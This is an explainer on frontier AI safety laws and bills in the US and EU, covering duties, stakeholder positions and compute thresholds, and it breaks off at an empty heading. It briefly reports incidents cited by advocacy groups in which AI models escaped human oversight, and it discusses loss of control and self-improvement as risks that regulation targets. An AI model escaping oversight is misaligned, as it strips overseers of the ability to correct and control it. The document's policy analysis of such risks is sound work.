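# Mandatory risk management and transparency duties for AI developers: where stakeholder positions converge and differ

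## What are these duties, and where do they stand?

Laws on frontier AI require the companies that build the most capable AI models to plan for severe risks, publish their plans and report serious failures to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws. The US Congress has several bills and drafts before it but has passed none. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes as they stood in June 2026. All nine include a written safety plan, an assessment of each model's risks, measures to reduce those risks, and publication of the plan.

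### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computation than a legal threshold, which most US texts set at 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, defines a frontier model as a foundation model above the threshold. Under the bill, a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

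An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips running continuously would take less than twelve days. The FRONTIER Act counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust how a model behaves. Lawmakers like this number because a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a stand-in for what the model can do, which is what they care about.

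A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer also passes a revenue or spending threshold, and most of the heavier duties fall on this group. The US texts address catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

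### The chain of duties

Under these duties, a developer first writes a safety framework, a standing plan that covers all its frontier models. The plan states which capabilities would count as dangerous, how the developer will test for them, who decides on release, and how the developer protects the model weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which would let anyone who stole them run the model). When a new model is ready or nearly ready, the developer assesses whether it has any of these dangerous capabilities. If it does, the developer reduces the risk, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, tightening security, or withholding the model. Several texts also apply the plan to internal deployment, since a company may use a model in its own work for months before releasing it.

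Companies must then publish the framework on their websites and release a transparency report with each new model. Under California's law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, that report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would weaken security.

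After release, the developer must report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of weights or loss of control of a model. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The texts differ on the last duty, an outside check. This can be a compliance audit of whether the developer followed its own framework or an adequacy assessment of whether the framework reduces risk enough, though some laws require neither.

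### Disclosure, conduct and performance

A disclosure duty requires a company to state how it manages risk. A conduct duty requires it to do what it stated. A performance duty requires it to be safe enough, whatever its plan contains.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to having outside biologists test whether each new model can help someone make a pathogen. The company breaches a disclosure duty if it never publishes the framework or leaves the test results out of its report. It breaches a conduct duty if it publishes everything but skips the test to meet a launch date. If it runs the test and follows its plan, but the model it releases still gives serious help to someone trying to make a pathogen, it has broken the law only if the law contains a performance duty.

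Drafters often put more than one of these duties in a single sentence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Writing and publishing the framework are disclosure duties, while implementing and complying with it are conduct duties. The conduct duties have an obvious weakness because they hold a company only to its own promises. A vague framework is easy to comply with, and a careful developer that promises a lot exposes itself to more penalties than a careless one that promises little. To address this, the July bill would require a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of enactment.

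Performance duties avoid that problem but raise a harder one, because someone has to decide how safe is safe enough. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This cost-benefit test requires estimating the probability of a disaster that has not happened yet. The July bill uses it mainly as the standard for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to make adequacy assessments.

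### From voluntary promises to statutes

These duties began as promises that no regulator enforced. In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to write and publish safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories.

California tried to go much further that year. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers put safety protocols in place before training began, build in a way to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties would have run up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" if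 smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts, who favoured transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection in their June 2025 report.

Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It keeps the framework, the transparency report, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but drops the shutdown requirement, the pre-training duties and the compulsory audits. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026).

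New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) was scaled back in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Fines for repeat violations are now capped at $3 million, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature had passed by early June 2026, departs from this pattern by making independent audits compulsory. CSIS concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed while those closest to existing company practice became law. That is a fair account of events up to June 2026, though the Illinois bill already fits it poorly.

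The European Union arrived at similar duties through a different process. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. CSIS does not think that the EU exported its rules to the United States. Many of the same people worked on the rules in both places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, backed SB 1047 and then led the group that drafted the Code's measures for reducing technical risk.

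### Washington's turn

For most of 2025 the Trump administration was mainly interested in stopping states from passing such laws. That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to models before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government used export controls to bar people without US citizenship from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps amount to a de facto licensing regime.

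Much of the testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It has no statute of its own. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that it exists because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it. A later secretary could presumably reshape it just as freely.

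The first serious bipartisan attempt to put these duties into federal law came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's frontier clauses closely track the state laws. The draft adds licensed IVOs and a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would also give CAISI a legal foundation and, according to a summary from Trahan's office, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

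In July the pair turned the frontier part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer with rising duties, and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill revived the idea that someone should be able to stop a model, weeks after CSIS had concluded that shutdown provisions had lost their support. An emergency order differs from SB 1047's built-in off switch because the government decides case by case. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees. In mid-September Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

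A draft by Senate negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

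In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier bills as of early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, none of them would displace stronger state laws.

The three bills differ most on performance requirements. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require specified levels of human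 oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They welcome all three bills and rank SAFE the strongest, but they consider the 18-month delay for most of its provisions a serious flaw.

| Measure | Sponsor or author | Dates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | AI companies | May 2024 | Voluntary |
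| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024 | Law; the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| SB 1047 (California) | Wiener (D) | Vetoed September 2024 | Dead |
| SB 53 (California) | Wiener (D) | Signed September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
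| RAISE Act (New York) | Assemblymember Alex Bores (D), Senator Andrew Gounardes (D) | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Illinois General Assembly | Passed by early June 2026 | State law; Trahan's office listed it among the state statutes in July |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft; its frontier part became the FRONTIER Act |
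| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), with Trahan (D) and others | 23 July 2026 | Referred to two House committees; not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | November 2026 | Proposed; Obernolte has not formally joined |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Senate negotiators | September 2026 | Known from press reports; not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare |
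| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline 19 November, text 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft; the only one of the December three with a Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will have to be reintroduced under new numbers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act may lose little. They were still asking for comments on the text when they published their outline, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

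The larger change is that Democrats, who wrote or co-wrote all three of the December proposals, will chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. They will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and most bills need sixty votes to get through the Senate. So far, the proposals have only one Republican co-sponsor in the House.

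The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. New York's law takes effect in January, whatever Congress does.

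## Who wants what, and what do they already agree on?

Most large developers, many legislators and a wide range of advocacy groups accept that the companies building the most capable models should plan for severe risks and publish their plans. The clearest evidence is a CSIS comparison of nine texts. Six are state measures: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts as of June 2026. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025. All nine include four basic duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, finds a similar core in the three state laws already enacted.

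The nine matching texts are weaker evidence of agreement than they might seem, because many of the same people worked on them. State lawmakers also coordinated their bills, and largely the same few companies commented on all of them. CSIS calls the shared duties the "minimum common denominator" that stakeholders would accept.

The texts also differ in scope. SB 1047 would have put duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters as well as developers, while SB 53 covers only developers. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the US threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The EU also covers more kinds of risk, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It covers more kinds of outcome too, including serious disruption of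 infrastructure, whereas current US bills focus on catastrophes.

### Same duty, different content

Two parties can support the same duty but mean different things by it. A company could meet a loosely worded duty to assess risk by asking its model a few hundred questions about pathogens, or by having biologists spend weeks trying to get dangerous help out of it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and grades AI companies, looked at seven of them in 2025. CSIS cites its finding that only three reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

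OpenAI and Anthropic both support independent assessment, but they propose different kinds. Under OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, an auditor would check each year whether a developer had followed its own framework. Under Anthropic's, an evaluator would publish its view of how dangerous a developer's models are.

### What the developers want

Anthropic's position has changed a lot in eighteen months. In July 2025 it wanted a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests, but leaving the content of the framework mostly to them. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that leading companies were already making such disclosures voluntarily, and that a law would stop them from withdrawing the disclosures as models became more powerful. The company opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods "become outdated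 within months", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). The duties would have applied to companies with around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explained why the company had endorsed SB 53 and again praised the flexibility the law left to developers.

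By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought transparency was no longer enough. He proposed that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass through technical testing, overseen by a regulator patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that they had followed their framework, and give an outside evaluator access to their most capable models. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue. Anthropic offered several options on blocking dangerous models and did not choose between them.

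On 16 October, Politico reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account, according to which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have displaced some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

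Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured and read the draft as a sign of the compromise Anthropic would settle for. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the text.

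On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes one by one:

- Companies would assess risk each time they began training a frontier model or put one to internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
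- Evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
- Further rules would moderate the pace of progress across the whole industry.

Amodei would let the government act against an "unacceptable risk to the public" if it follows a defined procedure. This threshold is much lower than the one in the October draft, which requires an imminent catastrophe.

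OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. The federal blueprint it published on 2 June 2026 is more modest. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews it clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, developers would evaluate severe risks, publish frameworks and transparency reports, and hire an auditor every year. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block a release, and developers could proceed if it missed its deadline. Companies would stay liable for severe harms, and federal law would incorporate and then displace the state laws. Khan's main worry is that Congress could displace state law in a day, while the testing methods and trained auditors the plan relies on would take years to develop.

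OpenAI's leaders have since gone further. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day as Amodei's essay, calling for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This requirement is closer to OpenAI's old licensing proposal than to an evaluation that cannot block anything.

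Google DeepMind puts more weight on standards developed by the industry. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that, in the EU debate in September, DeepMind and Anthropic argued that fast-changing industry practice, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and prevent a race to the bottom. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has also endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". Neither statement commits a company to any particular duty. Meta has been the most resistant of the large American developers in Europe. In July 2025 it refused to sign the Code of Practice, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond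 the AI Act.

The companies have disagreed most sharply over how much outsiders should see. A group of general-purpose model providers opposed compulsory outside assessment in a joint paper on the EU Code's second draft, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They called deep access for evaluators, which can extend to a model's internal workings, a "red line" because weights or trade secrets could leak through any outsider who has it. Anthropic's June framework addresses this risk by requiring evaluators to meet security standards.

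### Open-source developers, investors and trade associations

Developers who publish their model weights have a more basic difficulty, because once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see what they do with the model or take it back. The providers' paper argued that open-source developers could not comply with a proposed duty to use licence terms to make downstream companies evaluate their own systems. It made a similar point about monitoring a model after its retirement.

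The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all prominent opponents of SB 1047, used a related argument against the bill in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz warned that holding developers responsible for what others did with their models would discourage open releases, on which many startups depend. Safety advocates start from the same facts but argue that open models should be checked before release, because nobody can recall them or keep their safeguards in place afterward.

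### What advocacy groups want

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, which was then working on an AI bill, to set out the least they would accept from a federal law. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, which published the letter (ARI, 2026). The government would set mandatory safety standards, since companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Independent evaluation would be compulsory and cover models in internal use as well as public releases. States would remain free to add stricter rules.

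Groups that rarely work together signed it. They include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which focus on catastrophic risk; Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology; and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories cited incidents over the summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and accused companies of not being fully open about them.

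ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds a procedure for restricting or pausing a model, and says that the government should do the outside checking itself until a reliable private market for it exists. ARI opposes letting companies set their own standards because, it argues, all three of the top developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years.

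On state law, though, ARI, one of the industry's critics, and Anthropic, a leading developer, agree almost word for word. Both would let Congress displace state law only for the specific functions it has "expressly chosen to occupy", and both say that complying with federal law should not make a company immune under state law. This agreement made the October draft, which would override some state laws, more of a surprise.

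Safety groups are less united about private verification. *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, collects reactions to the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A sponsor has reason to select favorable reactions, but several of these include reservations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but still wanted some flaws fixed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked that federal law leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers. ARI does not object to private verifiers in principle, but holds that they can never substitute for the government's own authority. Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's direction and also signed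 the September letter, so the two camps overlap.

No labour union or large civil rights organisation, such as the NAACP or the ACLU, signed the letter. The subject matter is probably one reason. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint defines safety in terms of catastrophes and leaves out discrimination, privacy, fraud and job losses, which drive most AI regulation. The same is broadly true of the US frontier laws. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA did support SB 1047, but much of unions' effort has gone into rules for the workplace. For example, the California Labor Federation sponsored a 2025 state bill to limit the use of automated systems in firing and disciplining workers, which Newsom vetoed.

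### Too early or too weak?

Some critics reject the shared ground because they think lawmakers are moving before the science is ready. A law can require only tests that exist, and Khan, who wants the rules to work, concedes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself. A standard written now might lock in bad tests. This is a good argument against detailed performance standards but a poor one against disclosure, because companies already publish frameworks and test results. Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could put into effect soonest. Anthropic argued in 2025 that if people disagree about how large the risks are, publication gives them evidence to settle the disagreement.

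David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, raised a different objection in September, arguing that companies that want to slow down can simply do so (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei replies that one company's restraint does not bind its rivals, and that a single defector could put the public at risk. Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. It delayed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei suggests that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two periods fits his argument that a company will accept more delay if its competitors must accept it too, but it also shows that Anthropic could do more voluntarily.

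Washington has been slow to respond. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political intransigence there in September, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The other labs have been more receptive than that phrase implies. Altman agreed with Amodei's first essay within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its general direction, though none of them has endorsed all five principles.

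People at the other end want development to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, has argued for an international halt. It argues that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, so a developer could publish an excellent framework, follow it fully and still cause a disaster. According to VandeHei and Allen, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models entirely. Malo Bourgon, of the Institute, still signed the September letter, which asks for much less. Because the letter's demands are a minimum, people can sign it and still support a halt.

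Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and developers can build it safely. The last reason matters most, since Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement with the Institute is therefore largely about whether anyone can control such systems, which no disclosure law can settle.

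### Do these rules protect the largest companies?

Sacks calls the November plan from Anthropic chief Amodei an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks wrote that testing, audits and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

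Whether the charge holds depends on which companies the rules would cover. Under Anthropic's June framework, a company has duties only if it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, however large its model. A business that adapts someone else's model for its own customer service would normally be exempt too.

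Sacks has attacked the computing threshold in particular. In October, he wrote that the leaked draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). More companies will pass 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper, but most of them will still be exempt if the law keeps a money test like the one in the June framework. Sacks also acknowledged that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", so the two sides disagree less than the language suggests.

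The cost argument is stronger for companies that have just passed the threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.05% at one earning $20 billion. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier tier. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by phasing in duties or by paying for evaluations from a common fund, an option mentioned in Anthropic's framework. Exempting more companies would also reduce it, but a small company's model can be dangerous too, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047.

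Capture can also make rules too weak, and there is better evidence for this. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. According to Politico, Anthropic's leaked draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Most of the duties dropped from state bills were ones the industry fought. Large developers have been more successful at keeping their own obligations light than at imposing heavy ones on smaller rivals.

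### Positions compared

The table sorts the main parties by their stated positions. "EU Code providers" are the companies behind the joint position paper. The last column lists only parties whose published demands leave the issue open, and a party missing from a row may still have a view.

| Issue | Agreement | Conditional agreement | Opposition | No stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for frontier developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, ARI, coalition letter | Sacks: some ideas, for "true frontier companies" only | | |
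| Publishing risk information | Anthropic, OpenAI, ARI | EU Code providers: less detail than the draft Code required | | |
| Compulsory outside assessment | Anthropic, OpenAI, ARI, coalition letter | | EU Code providers | |
| Safety standards set by government | ARI, coalition letter | Google DeepMind and Anthropic: industry practice with government oversight; OpenAI: methods developed jointly with CAISI | EU Code providers: to binding guidance not yet written | |
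| Government power to block a model | ARI | Anthropic: under a defined procedure; OpenAI: none in June, proof of safeguards at each threshold in November | Sacks: to Amodei's plan | Coalition letter |
| Federal override of state laws | OpenAI | Anthropic, ARI: narrow, and only with a strong federal law; AVERI: once replacements are ready | Coalition letter: to replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones | |
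| Halt to frontier development | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | | Anthropic | Coalition letter |

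## Which developers and models should be covered?

Drafters can define coverage by training compute, by company size, or by letting a regulator designate particular models. The US texts combine compute with company size, and the EU combines compute with designation. The choice matters more as the duties get heavier. A small developer that crosses California's threshold must publish a short report with each new model. Under a licensing bill such as the MONITOR Act, a developer above the threshold would need approval before releasing a new model.

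### The thresholds

California's SB 53 uses the usual compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as it does in the FRONTIER Act. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, but most of the law's duties fall only on large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. CSIS treats this revenue test as a condition for any coverage, which overlooks the lighter duties on smaller frontier developers.

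New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million. The final act drops both cost tests and uses California's two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 has the same compute threshold and, like the other two states' laws, uses a revenue test only to identify large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

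The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is in the lowest tier, whatever its revenue. It becomes a large developer once it and its affiliates have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A very large developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. The 36-month window moves forward on the first day of every month, so a company can change tiers mid-year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. Very large ones must also retain an IVO.

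The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. Basic duties on technical documentation and copyright start at 10^23 operations, and the heavier duties on severe risk start at 10^25. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can also designate a model below 10^25 for the heavier duties, based on criteria in the Act that include the model's benchmark results and number of users.

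| Measure | Model threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; for fine-tuned models, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | None |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Large: over $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| RAISE Act, original | 10^26 and $100 million in computing; for distilled models, $5 million | No revenue test |
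| RAISE Act, final | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | Large: a revenue test |
| H.B. 4668 (Michigan, pending in June 2026) | $5 million in computing | Over $100 million in computing in the past 12 months |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | All frontier developers: over $50 million revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
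| EU AI Act | 10^23 for basic duties; 10^25 or designation for the heaviest | None |

### Working out a model's compute

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on), and then by six. They use six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go toward making the model's prediction, and about four go toward working out how to adjust the parameters.

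A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but used less than a fifth of the compute needed for the US texts to cover it. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

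Training after the first run can push a model over the threshold. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model had trained it on only 30 trillion tokens, the first run would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the US threshold. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over it. Companies now use reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason, so a rule that ignored it would miss a growing share of the computation used in training.

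Outsiders can rarely do this calculation because leading companies seldom publish the figures. In May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice apply only to those two companies. But Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for SB 53, so the public estimates clearly missed something. A regulator that relies on companies to report crossing the threshold needs some power to check their calculations.

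### Revenue or spending?

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and over the past three years has earned $60 million in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act because it passes both the $50 million revenue test and the $1 billion spending test. It would not be one under SB 53, because its annual revenue, at most $60 million, is below that law's threshold. California would require a basic transparency report and incident reports, while the federal bill would add a safety framework and an annual audit.

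The two tests can also give the opposite result. A retailer with $30 billion in annual sales might train one frontier model and spend $400 million on AI over three years. California would class it as a large developer, while the federal bill would put it in the lowest tier. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that California counts the whole company's revenue, not only what it earns from AI.

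Spending is a better measure than revenue of how much frontier work a company does, while revenue is closer to a measure of whether it can afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act moves a developer out of the lowest tier only if it meets both a spending and a revenue test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but had no product to sell would therefore stay in that tier, even though it might have one of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic's June framework avoids this gap by covering developers that meet either test.

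The text from the U.S. House of Representatives closes one loophole by counting money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A developer could not stay below the $1 billion threshold by recording part of its training costs as a long-term investment.

### How high should the line be?

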